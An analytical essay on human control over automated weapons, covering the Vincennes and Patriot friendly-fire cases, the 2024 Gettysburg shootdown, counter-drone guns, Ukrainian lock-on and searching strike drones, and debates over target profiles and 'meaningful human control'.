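On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai with some 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system recorded its own data, so the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) could compare what the consoles showed with what the crew reported.

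According to the recordings, the airliner climbed steadily inside its assigned airway and transmitted the code that air traffic control had given it. The ship's crew believed it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. They first identified it as an F-14 after receiving one brief transponder signal of a kind they associated with Iranian F-14s. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield, because an operator had left his equipment pointed at that area instead of following the airliner.

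In the last minute, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. The large screens the captain relied on could not show altitude.

The ship's radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away, closing at about 6 miles a minute. The captain, Will Rogers, had to decide by the time it was about 10 miles away, so the formula gives roughly six minutes. Seven minutes and five seconds actually passed between detection and the decision to fire. But Rogers learned of a possible threat only about four minutes before he decided, and the gunboats and a jammed gun took up much of his attention. The inquiry concluded that he really had less than a minute to decide. He had already let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point where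 he had planned to fire.

The officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending rapidly "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably wasn't decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. If Crowe was right, a correct reading might not have saved the airliner. But he was defending an American captain, and the investigators couldn't examine evidence held by Iran, such as the flight recorder.

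Crowe called the altitude error the most puzzling mistake. The inquiry blamed stress, which can lead people to reject information that doesn't fit what they expect. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds another explanation. Rogers asked about the contact by its track number, 4474, and heard that it was descending. But the computer had switched Flight 655 to a different number and given 4474 to a distant American jet, which really was descending.

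Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, but Crowe stressed that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Aegis measured the airliner's height correctly, but its track numbers may have helped to confuse the crew, so it is too simple to say that only the people were wrong.

A rule that someone must see the target would not have helped much either. Visibility was 8 to 10 miles, so a lookout could hardly have recognised the airliner before Rogers had to decide. The captain of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, had the best chance of stopping the attack. He had concluded from radar and the lack of fighter emissions that the contact was an airliner, but he assumed that the Vincennes crew had better information and did not pass this on.

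### Patriot in Iraq

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March.

The Patriot crew that shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. They queried the target's transponder and got no reply. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) concluded that they had followed their rules of engagement.

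The Patriot's target profile for these missiles was very broad because it covered the many types in use worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. A Tornado descending to land matched it, and the aircraft's transponder had failed without the airmen knowing. The battery also lacked the codes for a second kind of transponder query, and its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

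American investigators put more of the blame on the aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that the transponder failure led the Patriot to misidentify the jet. The British board agreed that the transponder had contributed, but listed seven other factors. Its list is more useful for judging the human's role, because several of the factors explain why the Patriot crew had no other information to check the symbol on the screen against.

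Waiting might have saved the Tornado, because the board found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew operating the system didn't know that, and if the symbol had been correct, they would have died waiting. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms.

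On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and reported it to the air-defence coordination centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery did too, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The three identifications were not independent, because the centre was working from the first battery's report and the second battery presumably had much the same radar and software as the first.

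The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, at least eight of them successfully, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The panel put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1, which makes automatic classification very hard. Software that mistook just one flight in 10,000 for a missile would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been for friendly aircraft.

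The panel thought a heavily automatic protocol would suit a large missile attack with few friendly aircraft about, but was a poor match for Iraq in 2003. It recommended giving operators more control over major actions, and improving transponders and the links between air-defence systems. The improvements to transponders and links were at least as important as the added control, because an operator with more control but the same screen would still have seen the Tornado shown as an anti-radiation missile.

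### The Army's way and the Navy's way

Kahn and colleagues use Aegis and Patriot to show how two organisations can run similar technology differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said the training relied on rote drills. On an Aegis ship, several sailors work to identify each track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Navy training also warned that transponder equipment might be faulty.

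In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. The human was formally in the loop, but the operators had learned to agree with the system. This resembles the automation bias that experimenters have looked for in laboratories, except that here the organisation had taught it to the operators.

The comparison shows that training and default settings can matter as much as the selected mode. It doesn't show which service's approach is safer, because the Navy's case is one disaster in 1988 and the Army's is a few weeks in 2003, with different threats and amounts of traffic. The Navy's caution about transponders could also lead to the wrong result, because under the same 1991 manual, crews were to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they couldn't get a correct reply.

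### Friendly fire since 2024

A more recent case weakens the contrast between the services. On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, shot down a Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken it for a Houthi cruise missile. Both airmen ejected and survived. The ship then fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet.

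The Houthis had just attacked the ships with drones and missiles, so the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg had reason to expect more. But The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes equipment that had been failing for days. The data link that shares aircraft positions kept dropping out, and the sailors on watch didn't know that the friend-or-foe system wasn't working. The cruiser had limited its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar.

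Human decisions made this worse. The Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and its crew had missed the planning for that night's air strikes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training and cohesion, and too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people didn't challenge one another's mistakes firmly enough. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators also found the crew had relied too much on information from the ship's technology.

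The Navy blamed the captain most. Investigators concluded that his decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, although he had lost track of the situation and his team couldn't help him regain it. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that the carrier group's first sign of serious trouble came when its legal officer noticed friendly markings on a supposed missile, and that a voice then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

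The captain had approved the shots, so removing an automatic mode would not have prevented this, though a working friend-or-foe system probably would have. The Navy found the same software fault on other ships and has since spent more than $55 million correcting weaknesses in Aegis.

Pilots make such mistakes too. On 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es. All six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported, while the military was still investigating, that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was believed to be responsible. If the report is right, a pilot flying over his own country misidentified an ally's aircraft at about seven in the morning.

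### Why critics accept automatic defence, and where the exception fails

The usual exception, for good reasons, covers weapons that destroy incoming munitions such as missiles, rockets and shells. The moral arguments from restraint and dignity don't apply to a missile with nobody aboard, and its speed and course make it fairly easy to recognise. The defensive weapon protects a known place, usually with people nearby who can switch it off. Without automatic fire, the people it protects may die.

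A weapon fires at whatever matches its target profile, which isn't always a munition. Patriot software classified both aircraft that the system destroyed in 2003 as missiles, so the exception for munitions would have covered them. The case for automatic fire therefore depends on what else in the weapon's airspace could match the profile.

A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an incoming missile would certainly kill 40 sailors unless the crew fired, and firing would certainly destroy whatever was there. Counting only lives, the crew should fire if the chance that the contact is a missile exceeds:

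people aboard if it isn't a missile ÷ (people aboard + 40)

| If it isn't a missile, it is | People aboard | Fire if the chance of a missile exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A decoy or a flock of birds | 0 | 0% |
| A friendly two-seat jet | 2 | About 5% |
| An airliner | 290 | About 88% |

The law doesn't let attackers settle doubts about civilians by adding up lives like this, and real missiles often miss. But the table shows why the same firing rule can be sensible on the open ocean and reckless near an airport, and why friendly jets are hard to protect. A crew that cares about both its own ship and the pilots might rationally fire on weak evidence, so better transponders and separate return routes for aircraft would save more pilots than telling crews to be careful.

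Crews usually have much more time to deal with airliners. An airliner cruising at 10 kilometres rises above a ship's radar horizon about 430 kilometres away and, at 250 metres per second, would take almost half an hour to reach the ship. An automatic mode could be set not to fire at anything that high and slow, leaving those contacts to people. Flight 655 was close because it had just taken off from a nearby airfield, but the crew still had seven minutes.

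The exception shouldn't extend to crewed aircraft in general. A hostile bomber may be as dangerous as a missile, but it has people aboard and can resemble a civilian aircraft. An enemy could exploit such a rule by flying a bomber like an airliner. Crowe argued in the Vincennes case that an attacker might prefer to use an air corridor if that confused the ship. But that risk calls for a person to decide with more information, and there is normally time for that.

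### A machine gun for shooting down drones

Small drones also strain the exception. In July 2026, the US Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog, a weapon station that detects and tracks drones and automatically aims a machine gun at them. The Marines plan to add it to a pair of vehicles that now rely mostly on electronic warfare, and the Army and Navy already use it, according to Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026).

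The main reason for wanting the Bullfrog is cost. An Iranian Shahed drone can cost around $35,000, while some of the interceptors that American forces have fired at Shaheds cost about $4 million each, more than 100 times as much. Allen Control Systems, the Bullfrog's manufacturer, says it can destroy a drone for as little as $10. Cheaper shots remove one reason to hesitate before firing, which helps in defending a base but is a drawback when the target is uncertain.

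The version with the M240 machine gun has an effective range of about 800 metres. If a drone flies at 50 metres per second, roughly the speed of a Shahed, and the gun must stop it at least 200 metres away, the gun has 12 seconds to hit it. But if a radar detects the drone at 5 kilometres, the Marines have another 84 seconds before it comes within range. They can use that time to decide whether to fire, and leave the aiming to the machine. Automatic aiming works with either human approval or a human veto, so calling the weapon "autonomous" doesn't settle which one the Marines should use.

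A person usually has time to approve the shot against a single drone. Ten drones arriving together would leave about eight seconds for each, and a small drone that appears from behind a building might leave almost none. The case for letting the gun fire by itself is strong in those situations, at least around a base in open country.

Although nobody is aboard a drone, shooting it down over a town can endanger people behind and beneath it. Bullets that miss can travel far beyond half a mile before they come down, and a damaged drone may drop its explosives on a street. The drone might also belong to a journalist or a rescue team. Identifying it correctly does not reduce the risk from stray bullets or falling explosives.

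The manufacturer says the gun can attack drones of up to 1,320 pounds, about the weight of a small two-seat aeroplane with people in it. Software that relied mainly on size and speed could confuse a large drone with a light aircraft, so the exception for targets with nobody aboard would again depend on how well the weapon tells the two apart. The wider Marine programme covers missiles and aircraft as well as drones, according to Allen Control Systems.

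But human eyes can also help here. At 800 metres in daylight, a Marine with a good camera can often see whether a target has a cockpit and whether flats stand behind it. Commanders could block the gun from firing towards buildings and require a person to approve shots over the rest of the town, while allowing automatic fire over an empty approach to the base.

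## Strike drones that lose contact with their operator

The pilot of a small strike drone in Ukraine often has much longer to decide than a ship's crew facing a missile, because the drone is slow. At 30 metres per second, it takes 11 minutes to fly 20 kilometres. In that time a pilot with a clear video feed could study a lorry, ask a colleague about it and call off the attack, but jamming often cuts off the feed.

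### Why the picture disappears

Many of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. Jammers drown out the radio link with powerful noise on the same frequencies. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes Russian long-range jammers that disrupt links over wide areas and portable ones that protect a valuable vehicle or position within a radius of 200 to 300 metres. The portable jammers interfere more with a final check of the target, because the pilot loses the picture just as the target becomes large enough to recognise.

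Drones can also lose contact without enemy jamming. Hills and buildings block radio waves, so a drone can lose its signal when it dives behind a ridge, and Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones. The signal can also arrive two to three seconds late. In that time, a drone flying at 30 metres per second travels 60 to 90 metres, and a lorry travelling at 64 km/h moves about 35 to 55 metres.

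Pilots have some ways to keep or regain the video feed when radio signals are jammed. A drone can trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect, but the cable adds weight and can snag. CEPA, another Washington research institute, reported from a Ukrainian drone unit that these simpler drones still dominated the battlefield. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed area so that the pilot can look for targets on the far side. Cruise control doesn't help if the jammer is mounted on the target.

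### Steered, lock-on and searching drones

Designers have dealt with lost contact in different ways. A human flies a steered drone all the way to impact. For a lock-on drone, a human selects the target and the drone finishes the attack alone. A searching drone flies to an area and chooses its own target there.

| Design | Perceives | Identifies | Judges | Authorises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | Yes, while the video lasts | Yes | Yes, and can reconsider until the end | Yes |
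| Lock-on | Yes, until the link fails | Yes, before or at lock-on | Yes, but can't reconsider once the link fails | Yes |
| Searching | No | Only a type of target, in advance | Only about an area and a type, in advance | The launch, but not the particular attack |

A lock-on drone can therefore meet all four demands, though the operator's view of the target is slightly out of date at impact. Most bombs and shells have the same limitation once released.

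The searching drone is an autonomous weapon, but the lock-on drone is not, because a human has selected its target. The two may look identical from outside, since both can carry a camera and a small computer and hit a moving lorry with no radio link. A manufacturer might turn one into the other with a software update.

### What the pilot confirms on the screen

According to CSIS, a VGI-9 pilot enters a PIN before the mission, flies to the area and watches a video feed with an enlarged picture in one corner. After visually confirming a target, the pilot activates the lock, and the drone flies itself into the selected point. If the link holds, the pilot can still make small corrections. In a similar system from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot flips one switch and a red square appears around the target. The module costs about $50 to $100.

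In these systems the pilot finds the target, but other systems suggest targets to the pilot first. The blog benborges.xyz (2025) relays a report by the German newspaper Bild on videos from Ukraine's Azov corps, in which the software draws green boxes around possible targets and purple boxes around those it has recognised. When the pilot approves an attack with the cursor, the box turns red.

The value of that approval depends on what the pilot can see inside the box. Suppose a cheap camera has a 90-degree field of view and an image 720 pixels wide. At 1 kilometre, the image covers a width of 2 kilometres, so each pixel covers almost 3 metres. A 7-metre lorry seen from the side is two or three pixels long. At 300 metres, the lorry is about eight pixels long and a standing person is about two pixels tall. Enlarging the picture on the screen adds no detail.

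Better lenses help, but they cost more and only partly solve the problem of when to lock on. A pilot who locks on from far away avoids the jamming but may be approving a blurred shape, while one who waits for a clear view may lose the link first. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit, locks on from 1 kilometre away. Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (roughly, "Found it, hit it, now without an operator") quotes a user who is delighted that the AI can box a target at that distance, when the pilot may not even see it. A pilot who approves a box around something they can't see has authorised the attack without identifying the target. This resembles the robot experiments, where people with nothing to check mostly deferred to the machine.

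Heorhii Volkov, who commands the unit that CEPA visited, said trees can confuse the targeting software and it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so his operators double-check its locks. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an AI programmer in Ukraine's National Guard said reliability drops quickly when a target is only a few pixels wide. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company, said in the same article that its model identifies Russian targets with more than 80 per cent certainty. That figure seems to be the confidence score the model displays beside each vehicle, which may differ from how often the model is right.

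### How much more often the drones hit

CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful engagements from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed with these figures, but some of the companies CSIS interviewed sell these systems, and the estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial. The study mostly describes the war up to 2024.

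CSIS summarises the improvement in success rate as three to four times, but that fits only the low end of the range its figures imply. A rise from 20 to 70 per cent is a 3.5-fold increase, and a rise from 10 to 80 per cent is eightfold. The gain also depends on the pilot. Front-line operators told CSIS that most small FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, while highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time. If highly skilled pilots also reached 70 to 80 per cent with the new system, their success rate would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as high as before.

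Even a rough estimate shows why armies want lock-on drones. At a 15 per cent hit rate, an army needs about 67 drones to get ten hits, and 57 of them miss or never arrive. At 75 per cent, it needs about 13, and three fail. Fewer failures could also spare civilians, because a drone that loses its link may come down with its explosives on somebody's house. But if attacks become cheaper and more reliable, an army may make more of them.

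The figures have two other limits. Operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank but may miss the tank's weakest point. Hitting the chosen target also counts as a success even if the pilot chose badly, for example by mistaking a farmer's lorry for an army one. The estimate is therefore good evidence that lock-on drones reach their targets more often, but it doesn't show whether they hit fewer civilians by mistake. It is also weak evidence about searching drones, because the operators in these attacks had normally confirmed the target before the drone took over.

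### How old the last look is

A lock-on drone that loses its link 500 metres from the target while flying at 30 metres per second would strike about 17 seconds later. In that time, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second may have moved 25 metres. A searching drone sent at the same speed to a place 20 kilometres away where a soldier was seen would arrive about 11 minutes after launch, when the soldier may be a kilometre away.

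| Distance from last human view | Time to arrive at 30 m/s | A walker may have moved | A lorry at 64 km/h may have moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m, the edge of a portable jammer's reach | 10 seconds | 15 m | 180 m |
| 500 m | 17 seconds | 25 m | 300 m |
| 1 km | 33 seconds | 50 m | 600 m |
| 20 km | 11 minutes | 1 km | 12 km |

The area in which the walker could be grows with the square of the distance they could have covered. A circle with a radius of 1 kilometre is 1,600 times as large as one with a radius of 25 metres. If there are ten other people per square kilometre in the fields, the small circle contains 0.02 of them on average and the large one about 31. After 17 seconds, the person nearest the last known position is almost certainly the one the pilot saw. After 11 minutes, a drone that attacks the first person it finds there will probably attack someone else.

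Visual tracking solves much of the problem for lock-on drones. The software follows the target from one video frame to the next and steers the drone towards it, so the 25 metres hardly matter as long as the lock holds. CSIS reports that the VGI-9 can hit vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h.

But tracking can't correct the pilot's original decision. If the pilot mistook an ambulance for a military vehicle, the drone still follows the ambulance. If the target passes behind trees or smoke, the software may lose it or pick up something else. Tracking alone also doesn't detect changes that affect whether the attack should go ahead. The drone keeps following a soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands, and a bus at 50 km/h could travel 230 metres in 17 seconds and end up beside the target. Software might break off the attack if it could also recognise surrender or buses, which is a separate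 task from tracking.

Tracking can't fill the 11-minute gap for a searching drone, because it starts only after the drone has found something. The drone has to identify a target afresh, and it can usually establish only that an object is of the right type, not that it is the vehicle somebody saw earlier. That difference may not matter if every vehicle in the area is military, but it matters a great deal on a road that farmers also use.

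Old observations are less of a problem when the target can't move. A pilot of the Lyutyi, a long-range Ukrainian drone that attacks oil refineries, told CSIS that before each mission he receives a 15-to-20-page plan for a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. But the plan can't show who will be working near the tanks that night.

### The test near Bakhmut

The best-known claim about searching drones is Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of the attack near Bakhmut. New Scientist published it under a headline that said fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) gives the publication date as 10 June 2026. Kokhanovskyy was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’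 drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

By his account, a Ukrainian unit sent ten quadcopters towards the front in about mid-2024. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* reports that they flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which the software searched for targets and attacked them. The unit had no video link. It later sent piloted drones, which found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers and one truck".

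The claim is plausible, but the evidence is thin. According to Glavnoe.in.ua's *No operator and no communication*, Kokhanovskyy wasn't at the test. He also has a commercial interest in the technology, and Kyiv has not officially confirmed the claim. The piloted drones showed only the aftermath, so something else on the active front could have caused some of the damage. The claim that this was a first is also doubtful, since reports from 2023 described Ukrainian drones finding and attacking vehicles without human help.

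If the account is accurate, the test met none of the four demands for the particular people who died. Someone chose the area and authorised the launch, and may have had good reason to believe that only soldiers were there. But ten minutes is long enough for someone to walk 900 metres into the area, and no one could have called the drones back.

People also disagree about why Ukraine didn't repeat the test. Kokhanovskyy says government restrictions stopped the project. An academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the attack must have shown humans to be more effective. The second explanation has some support. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot, including tanks in a field. He expected the drones' detection to improve with time.

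### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48, at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times reported on 24 August that AI had guided the drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators.

Investigators say the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia was one of about six flying together, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Inside, investigators found small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars each. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted, so they could view its stored images of the terrain and read code that they say showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise. They believe an operator programmed it to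 fly to a particular site, such as a petrol station, and pick out a target there, such as a propane tank.

The missing antenna and radio silence indicate that nobody was steering the drone, but a drone flying to a fixed point by matching terrain images would also have no antenna and send no radio signals. The main evidence that the drone could choose a target is the code. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Ukraine also has an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians. The case is better documented than the one near Bakhmut, though independent experts would need access to the code to settle it.

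Even if the investigators are right, the software probably did not select these three people as targets. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, scattering fragments. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that civilians were sheltering nearby. On this account, the immediate cause of the deaths was the drone's collision with a building, and the people who programmed it had already chosen to attack a petrol station in a city.

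A pilot with live video might have steered the drone over the building, or seen the civilians and turned away, but might also have hit the propane tanks and killed more people. A final check would have saved lives only if the person making it was willing to spare civilians, and whoever sent an explosive drone to a petrol station may not have been. A legal inquiry should therefore start with the decision to attack the petrol station, which investigators can assess without proving what the software selected.

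### What Ukraine allows

Ukraine's official position is that it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Ukraine has also supported United Nations resolutions that emphasise the human role in using force. CSIS found that Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, but that people still made the decisions to attack.

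Accounts of the prohibition differ. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on using AI during the final stage of an interception. Taken literally, this would outlaw the lock-on drones that Ukrainian units use every day. Dev.ua, citing New Scientist's sources in the defence industry, describes a narrower ban on using AI against enemy personnel in the final stage. Another Small Wars Journal note, *Line Crossed?* (2026), refers to a ban on "fully autonomous targeting" at that stage. The most sensible reading is that pilots may let software finish an attack on a target they have chosen, but may not let it choose a person to kill. None of these accounts quotes the rule.

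The government does not appear to have announced a repeal in 2026, but in practice it has moved towards more autonomy. In July 2025, Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, told RBC-Ukraine that fully autonomous drones might still be years away. A year later, Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said Ukraine was testing AI systems that select targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza notes that nobody has reported any deaths from attacks by these systems. Officials at the June press event had already said the government and companies were discussing looser rules.

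In September, the Defence Ministry and Brave1, the government's defence-technology programme, tested drones that can detect and strike moving ground targets by themselves. Six of the seven companies' systems passed, and the testers recommended buying them, according to OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), an automatically generated summary. Passing the test does not mean that soldiers will be allowed to let the drones strike by themselves. In October, Ukrainian soldiers told Radio Europa Liberă that humans still decided whether to attack (*Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA, pe fondul intensificării dezbaterii*).

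Fedorov's case for going further, as NV's *Robotics will inevitably reshape warfare, Fedorov says* reports, is that machines should do the fighting "wherever possible" to preserve soldiers' lives. This is a serious argument for a country that is short of soldiers and whose drone crews are themselves targets. But if a pilot far from the front can approve the target before the link fails, the argument supports lock-on drones about as strongly as drones that search for targets. It favours searching drones only where jamming prevents anyone from seeing the target at all, which also means nobody can check for civilians.

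If the ban covers only attacks on personnel, the Crimean and September tests may not have broken it, provided the drones were searching for vehicles. But a drone that selects and hits a lorry will usually kill the driver too, and the driver may be a civilian.

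## Limits set in advance, and what current rules require

Nobody can call back a drone that has lost its link, but the people who launch it can decide in advance what it may strike, where and for how long it may search, how many attacks it may make, and what should make it break off. These limits are the main alternative to a final check. Controllers were already setting limits of this kind in 2003, when they cleared aircraft over Iraq to attack within a given area.

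In August 2019, Article 36, the British group that wants to ban weapons aimed at people, published an analysis of how such limits work. Its author, Richard Moyes, distinguishes applying force to a "where and when" from applying it to a "what". A gunner picks a place and time, believing the enemy will be there. Someone who launches a searching drone picks a target description, and the drone strikes wherever and whenever its sensors find a match. That person has to consider everything in the area that might match, not only the enemy.

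### Choosing the limits

The description is the target profile, and Moyes's simplest example is a landmine. One common kind of anti-personnel mine explodes when anything presses on it with more than 10 kilograms, whether a soldier, a child or a sheep. An anti-vehicle mine might need more than 150 kilograms, so a tractor would set it off but someone on foot would not. In both cases, weight is a measurable stand-in for an enemy, and stand-ins nearly always include some wrong objects or miss some right ones. Some profiles are much more precise than others. The sound of one particular warship may match almost nothing else, while engine heat matches any vehicle with a running engine.

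Moyes argues that commanders need to know what else fits a weapon's target profile, though not the sensor settings. That depends on honest testing. If engineers test a heat-seeking weapon only on armoured vehicles and then report that it attacks armoured vehicles, a commander may send it down a road full of vans, unaware that it could attack them too. Machine learning makes this harder because a learned profile can produce false matches that look nothing like the target to a person. Moyes suggests banning profiles that change during use, since the weapon would then be applying a description that nobody had approved.

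Limits on area and duration keep the attack within a setting the commander knows something about. A cap on the number of attacks restricts how often the weapon can repeat a mistake, and a smaller warhead reduces the harm from each mistake.

Designers can also program a weapon to break off an attack under set conditions. It can easily stop when its time runs out. It can also stop at the edge of its area if it can track its position, but an enemy may prevent this by jamming satellite navigation. Recognising something protected, such as an ambulance, is harder, and Moyes objects to relying on it. The law presumes that objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, but a weapon that spares only the ambulances it recognises in effect puts the burden of proof on civilians. He suggests that commanders should ignore such features when they estimate civilian harm, so that the features could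 save lives but could not justify a riskier attack. This may be too strict if the feature works well in tests, since a commander who leaves it out of the estimate might choose a bomb that can't break off at all.

### Warships in open sea and lorries in a town

Suppose a drone can carry a profile for either warships or army lorries. With both profiles, it recognises 90 per cent of its intended targets and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian ships or vehicles for them. If it examines everything in its area, the share of matches that are wrong is:

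(civilian objects × 0.01) ÷ (civilian objects × 0.01 + intended targets × 0.9)

| Search area | Intended targets | Civilian objects | Right matches, on average | Wrong matches, on average | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 2 warships | 5 merchant ships | 1.8 | 0.05 | About 3% |
| Whole town | 5 army lorries | 2,000 vehicles | 4.5 | 20 | About 82% |
| Depot on the edge of the town | 5 army lorries | 20 vehicles | 4.5 | 0.2 | About 4% |

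The numbers are invented. They assume the software is equally accurate in all three rows, so the share of wrong matches differs because of how many civilian objects it examines. Confining the drone to the depot reduces that share almost to the level at sea. A cap of three attacks would not change the share, but it would limit mistaken strikes in the town to at most three instead of about twenty. In practice the software would probably do worse in the town than at sea, because an army lorry resembles a civilian one more than a frigate resembles a container ship.

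The count of civilian objects also has to stay correct until the drone has finished. Suppose a patrol aircraft maps every ship in the search area and in a belt of water around it. The map stays accurate for roughly as long as the fastest ship outside the belt would take to cross it. For a half-hour search, the belt would need to be about 14 kilometres wide if that ship is a merchant ship travelling at 15 knots. A fast ferry at 35 knots would require a belt of about 32 kilometres, which an aircraft with a good radar can still map.

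A car half a kilometre from the depot, travelling at 50 km/h, arrives in 36 seconds. People can also walk out of buildings that no camera could see into. The commander's count may therefore be correct at launch but wrong by the time the drone arrives.

| Error | Warships in open sea | Lorries in a town |
|---|---|---|
| A civilian object matches the profile | A narrow profile and an area away from shipping lanes prevent most cases | A small area helps, but similar lorries may still match |
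| Civilians arrive after launch | A short search and a checked belt of water prevent most cases | Only a later look could catch it |
| A bystander is next to a real target | Uncommon, though a fishing boat may be close by | Only a later look could catch it |
| The crew surrenders | Only a later look could catch it | Only a later look could catch it |
| The profile is faulty and keeps matching wrongly | A cap on attacks limits the damage | A cap on attacks limits the damage |

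A commander can rule out most mistakes at sea in advance, whereas in a town the most likely mistakes arise after launch. Some cases at sea are still hard. Several navies may operate the same class of frigate, so a profile that fits the enemy's ship can also fit a neutral one, and someone has to check for neutral warships before launch. A warship may also have stopped to pick up survivors.

Keeping civilians out of a crowded place can sometimes make it more like the sea, where there are few civilians. Moyes points to a treaty rule that allows certain landmines only inside a marked, fenced and monitored area. This method suits a minefield on a border, but in a town it would require an evacuation, and an attacker who announced one might start treating anyone who stayed as a target.

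### "Meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Diplomats argue about these limits mostly through two phrases. One is "meaningful human control", and the critics who call for it disagree about what it involves. In Moyes's version, the user must understand the target profile, keep the area and duration small enough to judge the attack properly, make that judgment close to the time when the weapon starts searching, and remain responsible for the result. This is less strict than the name might suggest, because nobody has to watch the target.

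So a person can support meaningful human control in this sense and still accept an autonomous weapon that sinks warships without a final human check. Critics who want a human to select every target use the same phrase for a much stricter rule. The phrase also doesn't specify how large an area a weapon may search or for how long. Moyes thinks numerical caps on strikes are perhaps bound to be arbitrary and prefers general duties for now.

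The American phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. In a 2018 paper the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said there was no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment".

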